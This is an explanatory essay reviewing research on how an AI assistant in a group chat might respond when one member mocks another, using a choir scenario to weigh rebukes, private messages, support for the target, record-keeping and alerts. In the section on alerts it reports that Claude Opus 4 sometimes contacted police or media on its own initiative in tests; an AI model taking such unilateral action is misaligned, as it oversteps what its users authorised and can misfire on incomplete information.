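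Four of the seven styles moved the number and the share in opposite directions, so the ranking depends on which measure is used. Each style also reached only 258 to 509 people, and Hemphill and colleagues say they did not set out to test the styles individually. The results are a poor basis for choosing an assistant's tone.

They are more useful as warnings about particular messages. Apologising on someone else's behalf failed, according to the researchers, because it requires nothing of the person who gave offence. Memes and messages of avoidance got the most approval from other Reddit users, but memes were associated with more insults from the people who had been insulting others most.

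The trial measured only the insulters' behaviour, so it couldn't show how the appreciative replies affected the targets. One of those replies began, "You are in the right here". If the assistant told Marcus something like that in front of Dana, he might calm down, but she would have reason to feel that the assistant had sided with him. The assistant could instead appreciate something unrelated to the attack: "Marcus, your practice recordings help everyone. This clip hurts someone. Please take it down." Nobody has tested whether that avoids the problem.

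### Who delivers the rebuke

Years before the Reddit trial, Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, kept the rebuke the same and varied its apparent sender. He looked on Twitter for white men who had directed an anti-Black slur at another user. He kept only those who used offensive language in at least 3% of their tweets, and left out people who seemed to be joking with friends. Accounts he controlled then told these men that their behaviour was unacceptable. Each account appeared to belong to either a white man or a Black man, and had either many followers or few.

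Only the white man with many followers made a significant difference. The 50 men who heard from him used the slur an estimated 186 fewer times in total over the next month, or just under four fewer uses per man. The same words from a white man with few followers, or from a Black man with any number, had no significant effect overall. The rebuke worked only when the sender had both shared identity and status, although Munger had expected each to help separately.

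Munger also expected anonymous users to care less about a rebuke, but the reduction in slurs appeared only among them. Among users who gave a name or a photograph, a message from the Black man with few followers led to more slurs. These subgroups are small, but the result matters for a choir, where everyone knows who Marcus is.

Munger planned a second experiment, on harassment of women, but abandoned it because he could not collect a sample. Too many people on Twitter used the insults he searched for as terms of endearment among friends. An assistant in a private chat has to deal with such cases, whereas Munger could drop them and study something else.

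*Don't @ Me* (Munger, 2021) later used the same method on people who were uncivil in arguments about the 2016 US presidential election. Messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one, so the content of a rebuke can matter as well as its sender.

*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) reported better results than the later Reddit trial. A bot replied to aggressive Reddit users with a message that told them how most people behave, told them how people ought to behave, or appealed to empathy. All three kinds of message reduced verbal aggression compared with a control group that received no message. Bilewicz told Science in Poland that the bot appeared as a new user in a channel known for sexist comments and hate speech against women, and expressed its disapproval very politely.

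This bot may have done better for several reasons. A channel with that reputation probably attracts many frequent insulters, the group for whom Hemphill and colleagues also found some benefit. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the researchers did not control who received a message as strictly as in a randomised trial. This is a serious weakness when people's behaviour tends to improve anyway. Four of the seven authors also worked for Samurai Labs, the company whose technology the bot used.

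In all these experiments, the attackers had reason to think that a person had objected. An assistant in a group chat is labelled as an AI, which may reduce its influence. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues in which adults changed their answers to match other people's but not humanoid robots'. An assistant also has no followers, and it doesn't belong to the choir as the singers do. If Munger's result holds in a chat, the conductor or an old friend would have a better chance than the assistant of changing Marcus's behaviour.

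A public rebuke could work better or worse when the people in the chat know each other. A Reddit user can ignore a stranger's reply and never meet that person again, while Marcus will see the whole choir on Thursday. He has more reason to care what they think, but also more to lose by admitting in front of them that he was wrong. The trials on Reddit and Twitter can't show which matters more.

### What to say

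Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger reviewed research on 25 ways of answering harmful posts, from jokes to scientific evidence, in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025). They concluded that no strategy works everywhere and that little evidence supports any of them. Jokes and sarcasm may backfire if people find them insincere or offensive. Asking the attacker a question is one of the most popular approaches, but few researchers have tested it.

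In one experiment in the review, Hangartner and colleagues studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Some users received a reply that encouraged empathy with the people they had attacked, others received either a joke or a warning about the consequences, and a control group received nothing. Only the empathy replies consistently helped. People who received them were more likely to delete the original post, and they posted less xenophobic content over the next four weeks. By contrast, Schirch and colleagues report that messages about norms worked better than the one about empathy in the experiment by Bilewicz and colleagues.

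This disagreement arises partly because researchers use "empathy" loosely. Schirch and colleagues point out that some mean empathy with the target and others mean empathy with the attacker. An assistant might show the first kind by telling Marcus, "Dana worked on that solo for weeks", and the second by telling him, "It sounds as if rehearsals have been frustrating for you". The review should be read with some care because it appears to describe the experiment by Bilewicz and colleagues twice, once under the name of a 2012 study.

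Language models can write a new reply for each attack instead of choosing from a list. *Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention* (Park, 2026) compared three replies to each of 1,000 real attacks from social media. The first was a fixed reminder that Reddit does not tolerate harassment. The second came from GPT-4o, instructed only to write a bystander's response. The third came from AllyGPT, which was GPT-4o with detailed instructions based on psychological research. AllyGPT assessed how severe the attack was and whether it was aimed at a person or a group, then chose among calling out the behaviour, correcting facts, expressing empathy, advising the target to leave and changing the subject.

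Three graduate students in psychology rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| How likely the reply seemed to | Policy reminder | Plain GPT-4o | AllyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please other users | 3.50 | 4.14 | 3.98 |
| Improve the discussion | 3.81 | 4.16 | 3.89 |
| Change the attacker's behaviour | 3.06 | 3.83 | 3.45 |

The raters found the policy reminder clear but robotic, and thought it unlikely to persuade anyone because it didn't suggest a better way to behave. They liked the plain model's gentle tone and use of "we". AllyGPT's replies were more specific, but some included claims about what the attacker was thinking, which one rater found argumentative. The raters thought AllyGPT was less likely to change the attacker's behaviour when the target was an individual, like Dana, than when it was a group.

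AllyGPT did best on two of the three measures for mild attacks, but there were only 46 such attacks. Its definition of "mild" is also a problem because it covers any message without profanity, name-calling or threats, which would include Marcus's caption however cruel the clip. Because Marcus has singled out one person, AllyGPT's instructions would also favour comforting Dana and suggesting that she leave the conversation. Leaving is easy for a stranger on social media, but a choir member who left the chat would miss the rehearsal dates.

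All these ratings are better evidence of how a message sounds than of what it achieves, because they are guesses about what an attacker would do, made by people who had not been attacked. Park did not post the replies or measure anyone's behaviour. The Reddit trial did both, and found that no style of reply significantly lowered the odds that people would insult someone again.

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, tested whether language models could calm flame wars, in which people trade insults over many messages. They collected 737 heated threads from Reddit and asked 12 models to assess each conflict and write a message to calm it. Another language model graded the results against a list of principles drawn up for each conversation. Average scores ranged only from 7.81 to 8.41 out of 10, so the grading hardly distinguished small models from the leading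 ones of the time.

The researchers also had a language model simulate how the people in the threads would reply after a mediator stepped in. The simulated users used less hostile language and fewer exclamation marks, but argued almost as much as before. The result depends on how well a model imitates an angry person, and no Reddit user read any of the messages.

The most useful finding is how the models' messages differed from those of human mediators. The models wrote much longer messages that were harder to read, asked fewer questions, and addressed people as "you" less often. The human messages came from a different collection of threads, so the conflicts themselves may explain part of the difference. But the description fits a familiar kind of AI reply that is polite, thorough, and addressed to nobody in particular. Such a reply would stand out in a chat where everyone writes a line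 at a time.

Mediation also assumes a quarrel with two sides. A mediator acknowledges both people's concerns and guides them towards common ground, which makes sense when each has insulted the other. But Dana has only posted a recording. If the assistant asked her and Marcus to respect each other's point of view, it would treat her as a party to a conflict he started.

The plain GPT-4o replies in Park's study averaged 66 words, but an assistant could use 11: "Marcus, that clip makes fun of Dana. Please take it down." Here the assistant describes what the clip does without claiming to know why he posted it, and asks for one thing he can do at once. If he answers that it was only a joke, the assistant can repeat the request once and stop without arguing about what he meant, in line with Right To Be's advice to stay out of debates.

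### Writing to the attacker alone

Other members can't see a private message to Marcus, so he can take the clip down without appearing to give in. But they also see no sign that anyone objected, and the clip stays in the chat until he acts. Neither of the two main studies of private messages found that the messages changed people's behaviour.

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with the moderators of seven large subreddits from August 2023 to April 2024. They wrote to people whose comments the moderators had removed and a classifier had rated as toxic, and invited them to talk to a chatbot about their online behavior. Unlike the people in the earlier Reddit trials, these people knew they would be talking to software. Of about 7,400 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group, which never heard from the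 chatbot. The others could exchange up to 50 messages with it, but a typical conversation had three messages from each side.

The first chatbots, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, asked why the person had written the removed comment. Some then told stories or cited the subreddit's rules. Many people defended themselves or found the chatbots condescending. "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" one asked. For a second wave, the researchers gave the chatbots a more casual tone and had them ask broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever done something online that they weren't proud of.

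| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Invited people who agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Asking about a particular comment attracted twice as many people, but the conversations were worse. If everyone who agreed had talked to a chatbot, 1,000 invitations in the first wave would have produced about 24 reflective conversations and 58 hostile ones. The same number in the second wave would have produced about 31 reflective conversations and 10 hostile ones. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two waves, and they changed the invitation and the chatbots together, so it isn't clear which change helped.

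The conversations had no significant effect on behaviour in either wave. Over four weeks, people who had talked to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how many they posted or how many moderators removed. In the second wave, Reddit was no less likely to suspend them than the control group. Even people who had reflected on their behaviour did not improve noticeably more than the rest. Some had told the chatbot that they already knew their comments were toxic.

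Foote and colleagues think that the people who had good conversations may rarely have posted toxic comments to begin with, which would make any improvement hard to detect. People with a more toxic record were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Low participation would also limit the benefit of a better chatbot. If the 12% who took part had posted toxic comments at the same rate as the people who ignored the invitation, halving their toxic comments would reduce the total by only 6%.

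An assistant that writes to Marcus would be asking for much less. It would send one message about one clip, soon after he posted it, and he could comply by deleting the clip. Foote and colleagues couldn't measure whether people would delete a comment when asked, because the moderators had already removed the comments. Their result is a reason not to expect a private conversation to reform Marcus, but he might still delete the clip.

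People may respond better to an offer of help than to a warning. Schirch and colleagues describe a pilot project in which ten former extremists wrote private messages to people who seemed at risk of committing violence. Offers of help got a response 92% of the time, personal stories 78%, and messages about the consequences of violence only 15%. However, the former extremists could draw on experiences that an assistant doesn't have, and a response doesn't mean that someone has changed.

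In the second main study, Houtti and colleagues built a "virtual co-host" for video meetings, where people could see and hear each other. This labelled bot measured how long each person spoke and privately asked quiet participants whether they felt able to contribute. If they didn't, it sent the host private advice on including them, with a chart of speaking times. If they said that another member's behaviour was holding them back, it also asked the person who talked most to leave more room. The study included 68 students in 12 groups, seven of which had the co-host. Most students knew some but not all of the people in their group.

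Participants liked that the co-host messaged people privately. Even those who had said little did not want it to show the speaking times to everyone, because that would embarrass people. But the private messages did not change how people behaved. Two of the three big talkers it messaged never noticed, although it sent a new message every four minutes. The third read the messages and dismissed them: "I feel like I'm being fair to people and asking for input." Another person in the same meeting was frustrated by how little time there was for discussion. The hosts paid more attention and mostly found the advice helpful, but felt they were already including everyone.

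These results come from very few people. The co-host rarely found a reason to step in, so the researchers triggered its messages themselves in two of the groups, and some of the criticism may have been undeserved as a result. Talking too much is also a milder fault than mocking somebody, and easier to commit without noticing. Still, Marcus could tell himself that Dana would have said something if she minded, much as one host said of a member who had hardly spoken.

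The groups with the co-host still rated their communication as better, even when the co-host had sent no criticism. Houtti and colleagues attribute this to a placebo effect. Members of a choir could likewise report feeling safer with an assistant even though Marcus behaves as he did before.

Houtti and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of social pressure. They cite earlier research in which people who talked too much cut back when a display showed the whole group everyone's speaking time. People prefer private criticism because it puts less pressure on them, but that may also be why they ignore it. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no study in this field has compared the effects of sending attackers the same objection in public and in private.

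The researchers suggest two ways to add pressure without starting in public. In one, the assistant could write to Marcus privately first and raise the matter in the group only if he does nothing: "Please take the clip of Dana down. If it's still there at six, I'll ask in the group." This gives him a chance to save face, but it is also a threat from a piece of software, and Dana has to wait until six.

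The assistant could also pass on another choir member's opinion, which Marcus may find harder to dismiss than a machine's. It could say, "Someone in the choir asked me to tell you that the clip is unkind." The message has to be true, and the person has to agree to it. In a choir of nine, Marcus will also try to work out who it was, and he will probably guess Dana first.

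## Changing the subject, supporting the target and bringing in other people

The assistant can also help Dana without confronting Marcus. It can steer the chat away from the clip, message her privately, keep a record for her, bring in someone else, or help other members word their own responses. Researchers have tested most of these tactics less than replies to attackers, so targets' accounts of what helped are the best guide to several of them.

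### Changing the subject

An assistant that organises a choir's rehearsals can change the subject during an argument by asking a practical question, such as "We still need someone to open the hall on Thursday. Who has the keys?" The question would surprise nobody coming from the assistant, but a choir member who suddenly asked it might seem to be avoiding the argument. If the assistant has misread a friendly joke, the choir loses only a minute. The problem has to be real, though, because members would stop trusting an assistant that invented problems with the hall.

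Answering the target's own question does more for her. Suppose Dana had posted her recording and asked whether to breathe before the last phrase, and nobody answered because Marcus's clip came next. The assistant could write, "Dana, the score has a breath mark before the last phrase, so yes, take one there." That gives her one reply that treats her singing as worth discussing. But it also keeps the choir talking about her voice, when she may want them to talk about anything else.

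Few studies have tested distraction online, and none covers messages like these in a private group chat. The review by Schirch and colleagues has a category called "defuse and distract", but it includes jokes, ridicule, exposing someone as a bot and urging an angry person to seek help, all of which still address the attacker or the attack. Posting calming material, such as a video of a breathing exercise, is closest to what trainers mean by distraction, but Schirch and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish whether that works. In the choir it would be an odd choice, since it would amount to asking Dana to calm down when she has said nothing.

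The evidence on jokes is mixed. In one study that Schirch and colleagues describe, humour eased hostility among online gamers. In another, a humorous one-minute video was no better than a serious one at reducing harmful attitudes, and it sometimes made people react to hateful content more quickly. A German case study found that gentle humour lowered tension, while humiliating jokes made people who posted hate more resistant to change. An assistant could easily get this wrong, because almost any joke that mentions the clip also makes fun of Dana.

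Distraction may also have little effect on silent members. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that neither condemnation nor distraction changes bystanders' intentions much.

If the assistant skips over the clip and asks about the hall, Dana may not realise that anybody objects to the clip, because the assistant would do the same if it had noticed nothing. A distraction on a street can end the encounter because people walk away, but the clip stays in the chat, and someone who opens the app at midnight can add another laughing emoji and start it again. The assistant could reduce the first problem by also writing to Dana: "I changed the subject on purpose. I can do more if you'd like me to."

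### What targets say helped

The largest body of evidence from targets comes from the Youth Voice project, led by Stan Davis and Charisse Nixon. According to ASCD's *What Students Say About Bullying*, they surveyed more than 13,000 American students in grades 5 to 12 during the 2009–10 school year. Just under 3,000 had been hit, threatened, hurt emotionally or shut out at least twice in the past month. The researchers asked these students what they had tried, what adults and other students had done, and whether things then got better or worse.

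The students said peers who supported them helped more than peers who confronted the bully. Support meant spending time with them, listening, giving advice, helping them get away or helping them tell an adult. One student valued friends who "were always at my side to make sure I was OK." According to NetFamilyNews, students were much more likely to rate peers' positive actions as helpful than adults' or their own.

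Distraction also did well. The Human Rights Campaign's *What Kids Say Helps*, a handout based on the fifth-graders' answers, lists "Make a distraction, so the mean teasing stops" among the best things other children can do. However, children may use the word for two kinds of help. One student told the researchers that friends had talked about other things or gone out with them to keep their mind off the bullying. Those friends kept the student company, which a message about keys doesn't do.

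These are the targets' own judgments, which makes them more relevant to Dana than a count of Marcus's later insults. But the researchers did not assign students to receive particular kinds of help, and students whose friends spend time with them may recover faster whatever those friends do about the bully. The survey also asked schoolchildren about help from people, mostly in person, and an assistant can't keep Dana company in person.

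Studies of adults and of online abuse also suggest that support can help targets, within limits. Schirch and colleagues describe a study in which short messages of solidarity, such as "I've got your back", could reduce targets' sense of harm and isolation. They worked especially well when the sender belonged to the same majority group as the attacker. As a friend of Marcus's, the tenor might have a similar advantage, but the assistant belongs to no group in the choir. *Empowering bystanders*, a paper on bullying in universities, cites research in which support from colleagues protected targets only slightly, and protected women and people of colour less than others.

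### Writing to the target

A private message avoids putting Dana on display. The assistant could write:

"Marcus posted a clip of your solo with a caption that seemed unkind to me. I can ask him to take it down, tell someone you trust, save a record for you, or leave it alone. You don't have to answer."

The message shows her that somebody noticed and leaves room for her to say that she and Marcus planned the joke together. The assistant offers only things it can do, and it doesn't tell her how she must feel, which would be presumptuous when the only sign of distress is silence.

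Asking the target first whether she wants support would remove a doubt that holds many bystanders back. In *A Qualitative Vignette Study of Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Bystanders*, students in Finland wrote about what would help them respond to a racist remark and what would stop them. Many looked for a sign that the target wanted support, and some worried about how the target would feel if they spoke up in front of the whole class. An assistant can ask her privately, while a person in a classroom has to guess from her facial expression.

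If she doesn't reply, the assistant shouldn't treat her silence as permission to go ahead in public. It could write once more the next day and then stop. The Youth Voice results give some support for a later message. According to NetFamilyNews, one of the three most helpful things adults did was to check afterwards whether the behaviour had stopped. Asking her that is more useful than asking "Are you OK?", because the assistant can learn from her answer whether there is still something to do.

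### Drafting a reply for the target

Dana might want to answer Marcus herself but not know how. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model could help someone in this position. Twenty-six adolescents aged 12 to 18, some with risk factors for suicide, donated 80,053 Instagram direct messages. The researchers selected 100 cases in which somebody appeared to be harassing a donor and had Meta's Llama 4 Scout draft replies the donor could have sent. The model first chose a strategy, such as denouncing the behaviour or appealing to empathy, then wrote one or two messages of about 3 to 13 words each in the style of a teenager.

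Three evaluators compared each draft with what the adolescent had actually done. They preferred the AI's version in about 80% of cases when asked which would do more to stop the harassment, calm things down, strengthen the target's position or comfort the target. They chose the AI's version as the more natural-sounding one less than 10% of the time.

The three evaluators were young adults with some background or personal experience in mental health, online harassment or social media. They were not the adolescents who had received the messages, and nobody sent the drafts to a harasser. Before discussing their answers, the evaluators agreed only weakly (0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). After four meetings their agreement reached 0.98, so the meetings produced much of the unanimity. The evaluators didn't know which response was the AI's, but where an adolescent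 had not replied, the human response appeared as "Ignoring", which may have revealed which was which.

It is also unclear how many of the 100 cases were harassment. Human annotators found only 41 harassing messages sent to the donors, so at least 59 cases must have come from the researchers' automatic detector. When Lu and colleagues tested the detector on human-labelled messages, it caught 24 of 40 harassing ones and wrongly flagged 109 others. If it was no more accurate on the unlabelled messages, nearly half of the 100 cases would not have counted as harassment by the annotators' standard.

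That standard was itself unreliable. Two annotators gave the same label to 97.2% of messages, but harassment was so rare that, based on the published agreement score, they would have agreed on about 96.8% by chance. Lu and colleagues had a third person settle the disagreements. If people who can read the preceding conversation often disagree about which messages are attacks, an assistant has good reason to ask Dana before acting.

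The evaluators thought ignoring the harasser would have been better than replying in only 17% of the cases where they could compare the two. But among the Youth Voice students who had actually told the bully to stop, doing so made things better for 22% and worse for 32%. An assistant should therefore draft a reply if Dana asks for one, but shouldn't push her to send it.

### Keeping a record

Dana may later want to show the conductor what happened, but Marcus can delete the clip as soon as somebody objects. An assistant that receives every message is well placed to keep a record. A useful record would include the caption, the time, the replies and enough of the earlier conversation for a reader to judge whether the post was banter. Leaving out a message in which Dana had teased Marcus would be unfair to him.

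Limiting who can see the record is harder, and a record made for Dana could reach nearly everybody she would want to keep it from. If the assistant stores it in a memory shared by the whole group, a member who asks "What did I miss yesterday?" might get a summary of Dana's humiliation, and Marcus might ask what the assistant has saved about him. In a workplace, the employer may control the account and be able to read whatever the assistant keeps. The company that runs the assistant may also have a copy.

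The clip is the most awkward part, because if Marcus deletes it, the assistant's saved copy may be the only one left of something Dana wanted gone. It would be safer for the assistant to save the text and a description by default, and to ask Dana about the clip while it is still there. Once she has the record, the assistant could delete its own copy. If she never answers, it could delete the record after a week, but it would have to tell her the deadline, or she might assume the evidence was safe.

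Dana's consent doesn't cover the other people in the chat. The adolescents who donated their Instagram archives agreed to share them, but the archives also contained thousands of messages that other people had sent them. A record of the choir chat would include the two people who laughed and anyone who mentioned a doctor's appointment in between. Lu and colleagues removed names and places before researchers read the messages. Removing names wouldn't work here, because the conductor needs to know who posted the clip, but the assistant can at least leave out messages unrelated to it.

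### Telling an administrator or asking a friend

To delegate, the assistant first has to decide whom to tell about the attack. The Youth Voice students told people themselves, and their experience is a rough guide to what to expect.

| Whom the target told | Things got better | Things got worse |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | 36% | 15% |
| An adult at home | 37% | 16% |
| An adult at school | 38% | 27% |

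Telling an adult at school helped about as often as telling a friend, but made things worse nearly twice as often. This may be partly because adults heard about the more serious bullying, since two thirds of the students had told a friend and only a third had told an adult at school. But students also reported that things often got worse when adults told them to stop tattling or to solve the problem themselves.

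Like the teacher, a group administrator has powers that a friend lacks. Depending on the app, an administrator may be able to delete the clip or remove Marcus from the chat. The administrator may also respond clumsily. According to ASCD, talking to the whole class about the misbehaviour was more likely to do harm than good. In the choir, the equivalent would be a post asking everyone to be kind, which would embarrass Dana and let Marcus pretend it was about somebody else. So the assistant should ask for something specific: "Marcus posted a clip mocking Dana's solo at 7:40. Could you ask him privately to delete it? I haven't said anything in the group."

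If Dana needs company more than she needs the clip removed, the assistant can ask one member by name, such as the tenor, to ring her or walk home with her after rehearsal. Markey's early study of chat groups suggests that people are also more likely to respond when someone asks them in particular. However, the assistant could pick the wrong person. It knows who posts a lot and who replies to whom, but it may not know that Dana and the tenor used to be a couple. It would do better to ask Dana, "Is there anyone in the choir you'd like me to tell?"

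### When the administrator is the attacker

Suppose Marcus created the chat. An assistant with a fixed rule to report attacks to the administrator would send him a private message describing his own behaviour. He might delete the evidence, remove the assistant, or blame Dana for complaining. If he had also added the assistant, it might normally take its instructions from him.

Group members who won't confront an abuser may still tell someone else about the abuse. In Dillon and Bushman's experiment, most of the students who noticed the abuse but stayed silent gave the monitor or the chat a poor rating when the researchers asked.

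A choir can arrange in advance for members to get help without going through the administrator. When the assistant joins, each member could privately name a person to contact if something goes wrong, and the assistant could refuse to let the administrator see or change the choices. If nobody has named a contact, the assistant should skip anyone involved in the attack and ask Dana whom she trusts. That could be a second administrator, a member of the choir's committee or a friend outside the chat. The assistant shouldn't tell Marcus that it has bypassed him until Dana agrees.

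There may be nobody suitable in the group, particularly in a workplace where the attacker is the manager. The assistant can then point Dana to outside help, such as a union, a helpline or the app's abuse reporting tool. This leaves the decision with her and reveals nothing to anyone else. But a list of phone numbers can make her feel dismissed, so the assistant should offer to help with the next step, for instance by writing a short account of what happened.

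### Alerts to parents, employers and police

An assistant could also contact somebody outside the group without waiting for the target. AI companies have mostly written their rules for this with a single user in mind, and for situations much more serious than Marcus's clip. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer a conversation to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The next month it introduced alerts to parents whose teenage children showed signs of acute distress, again after human review, and acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms.

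An assistant may also take more drastic action. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model sometimes contacted the police or the media on its own initiative. This happened in tests where the model saw serious wrongdoing, had access to tools such as e-mail and had instructions to act boldly. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. Much of the information in a group chat is like this, for example when friends jokingly threaten to kill each other. Models can also report too little. In the experiments by Cassel and colleagues, they rarely filed a complaint even about a plainly hostile reviewer.

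When Lu and colleagues tested their detector, more than four in five of its flags were false. If every flag had sent an alert to a parent, some parents might have taken away a phone or called the school over a false alarm, and the adolescents would have learned to talk somewhere else.

Having a person check each flag would catch many of these mistakes, but that person would have to read part of a private conversation. All nine choir members would lose some privacy, not only Marcus. Alerting an employer carries a further risk, because a company that learns of an attack might protect itself from the target's complaint rather than protect the target.

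These objections weigh less when someone's life may be in danger and there is no time to ask. The case for alerting outsiders without the target's agreement is weak when the harm is an insult, a cruel clip or an exclusion, because even a correct alert takes the decision away from someone who has just had little say in what happened to her.

### Helping members speak for themselves

An assistant can also help a bystander write a message to send under the bystander's own name. By 2023, researchers had tried a version of this in conversations without an attacker. According to Brigham Young University, an experiment there and at Duke University had more than 1,500 people chat about gun control in pairs with opposing views. One person in a pair sometimes received an AI suggestion for rewording a message more politely without changing its content, and could use, edit or ignore it. Participants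 accepted 2,742 suggestions. Their partners reported better conversations and more willingness to listen, although nobody's views on guns changed. People who accepted suggestions may already have been more pleasant to talk to, so comparisons based on how many they accepted need some caution.

EmojiGen, a tool described in *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to bullying. The user picks an emoji, such as an angry face or a pair of hands forming a heart, and a language model turns it into a reply that fits the post. The user can then post, edit or discard the reply. The researchers tested EmojiGen with 90 people who had said they normally ignored online bullying or at most flagged it. For about ten minutes, they browsed an imitation social media site with nine posts about appearance, gender or race. One comment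 under each post was an attack. Half of the participants had EmojiGen.

| | Without EmojiGen | With EmojiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Comments supporting the target, per person | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Replies confronting the attacker, per person | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Confidence in defending others (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Knowing how to help (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Anxiety about stepping in (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Feeling responsible (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

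All the differences are statistically significant except the one in felt responsibility (p = 0.131). Qin and colleagues conclude that AI help can partly bypass a step of the five-step model, because people acted more without feeling significantly more responsible. That would be good news for the choir, where most members probably stop at the responsibility step. But a modest rise in responsibility could easily fail to reach significance in a study of this size, and the average did go up by 0.4 points. It is safer to conclude that people can step in more often without a large change in how responsible they feel.

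The increase in confrontation is the more convincing result. Every post on the site came with an attack, and the coders counted 97% of all comments as support for the target, so some of those may have been ordinary friendliness. A reply to the attacker is harder to mistake for small talk. Even so, participants had just read instructions for a new button and agreed to help keep the site positive. Unlike Dana's friends, they would also never meet the attacker.

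Participants used EmojiGen's words unchanged about 70% of the time, edited them about 10% of the time and otherwise replaced them with their own. One participant said the AI "sounded really fake" and not like a friend, and another called its comments "auto-generated and impersonal". A third thought lines like "That's not cool man" would leave a bully indifferent. People also felt the replies were too positive, and one objected, "It can not express my anger."

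That last complaint may be a point in the tool's favour. People who confront attackers without help often turn to abuse, as nearly a third did in the QQ groups, and a draft that leaves out the insults could prevent a second fight. The complaint about voice is more serious for a private chat, because friends know each other's writing. If three singers send Dana equally polished messages of support, she may guess that none of them wrote their own. The messages would then be weaker evidence that the singers care, which is much of what she would want to know.

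The assistant could avoid this by helping with the start of a message and leaving the rest to the sender. One EmojiGen user did this on her own, using the AI's comment as inspiration because she wanted to write in her "own tone of voice". The assistant might ask the tenor, "What did you like about Dana's solo? You could tell her that." He would have to write the sentence himself and include something that only a person who had listened would know.

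Young people have asked for something similar. For *Social Media Co-pilot*, Zou, Yang and colleagues interviewed ten students aged 9 to 14 and seven educators about a chatbot that would coach bystanders. Young people held back partly because they didn't know how to word a response, didn't know what would happen if they spoke up, feared retaliation, or sometimes felt little empathy for the target. Participants wanted the chatbot to be friendly and encouraging, and to give specific advice in words that young people could relate to. Five of the students and five of the educators later tried a prototype whose replies the researchers had scripted. Zou and colleagues didn't measure whether the prototype made anyone more likely to help.

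Bystanders can also practise intervening before they witness an attack. In *Supporting Bystander Intervention Through Conversational AI*, by Bae, Trenfield and colleagues, students at Boston College and elsewhere practised the 5Ds with a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude. The chatbot described a scene, such as a racist remark or pressure to drink, asked for at least three ways to respond, and commented on the answers. Other students wrote journal entries about bystander intervention, and a control group did neither.

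The first experiment offered four weekly ten-minute sessions and lost most of its participants. Of the 19 students assigned to the chatbot, nine answered the second survey and five the last. Willingness to intervene rose more among students who had practised than in the control group, but confidence did not rise significantly more. In the second experiment, which had 120 students and only two sessions, confidence rose significantly more than in the control group, but willingness did not. However, the published averages show the control group slightly more confident than the trained group after the sessions. The averages for the control and journal groups may have been swapped.

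Neither experiment found a significant effect on whether students said they had stepped in. Practising with the chatbot also didn't raise confidence or willingness significantly more than keeping a journal, so thinking about the subject for ten minutes may account for some of the gains. Bae and colleagues suggest longer training, but EmojiGen suggests that timing may matter too. Its users received help while they were looking at an attack, whereas the Boston College students had to remember their practice when something happened weeks later. An experiment that gave both kinds of help to members of the same real group chats could test whether timing explains the difference.

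## When intervening makes things worse

Any of these responses could leave Dana worse off than silence would. Marcus might become more stubborn, or take it out on her somewhere the assistant can't see. The choir might feel sorry for him. The assistant might have misread the clip, or Dana might have wanted everyone to forget it. Some of these harms appear in the chat within minutes, while others are barely visible.

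### An attacker who digs in

If the assistant publicly asks Marcus to take the clip down, he could refuse out of reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel their freedom is being restricted become motivated to restore it, often by doing what the other person wants to prevent. Marcus may have half forgotten the clip until the assistant asked him to delete it. A private message can also provoke reactance, and a deadline should make the reaction stronger because it leaves him less choice.

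He could also refuse out of shame. Eight other people learn from the request that he has behaved badly, and he can win back some standing by showing them that he doesn't take the assistant seriously. That only works with an audience, so a private message should avoid the problem.

His next message gives some idea of which it is. If he posts a second clip or asks since when he needs permission, he is probably reacting to the restriction. If he appeals to the others ("Come on, you all laughed") or mocks the assistant, he is more likely defending himself in front of them. In that case, moving the conversation to a private chat might still help.

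Without a direct comparison of public and private objections, the nearest evidence comes from an AI that corrected factual mistakes in public. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice assistant that joined video meetings about a research paper and spoke up when somebody got the paper wrong or couldn't remember a detail. Over 14 sessions with 23 participants, Jarvis decided to speak 164 times. It was right 148 times and partly right 15 times, and it never delivered its one wrong answer. One participant said that being corrected "over and over" was "a little embarrassing", though 14 of the 23 thought Jarvis intervened about the right amount. But being corrected on a sample size is a much smaller matter than being told you were cruel to a friend.

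Jarvis either waited for a gap in the conversation and spoke, or raised a hand on the screen and waited for the session leader to call on it. On a five-point scale where 5 meant not at all intrusive, participants rated speaking directly 3.57 and the raised hand 4.70. Ten preferred the raised hand, five preferred Jarvis to speak directly, and eight said it depended. Everyone tried the raised hand second, so growing used to Jarvis may partly explain the difference. Oh and colleagues suggest that the raised hand saves face, because the group decides whether a correction is worth the embarrassment.

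This would be hard to copy in the choir, because if the assistant raised a hand just after Marcus posted his clip, everybody would know what it was about to say. A side effect of the raised hand looks more useful. Jarvis showed its answer on the screen while it waited, and sometimes a participant read it and said it first. If the assistant privately showed the tenor its objection, he could make the point himself, and Marcus would hear it from a friend.

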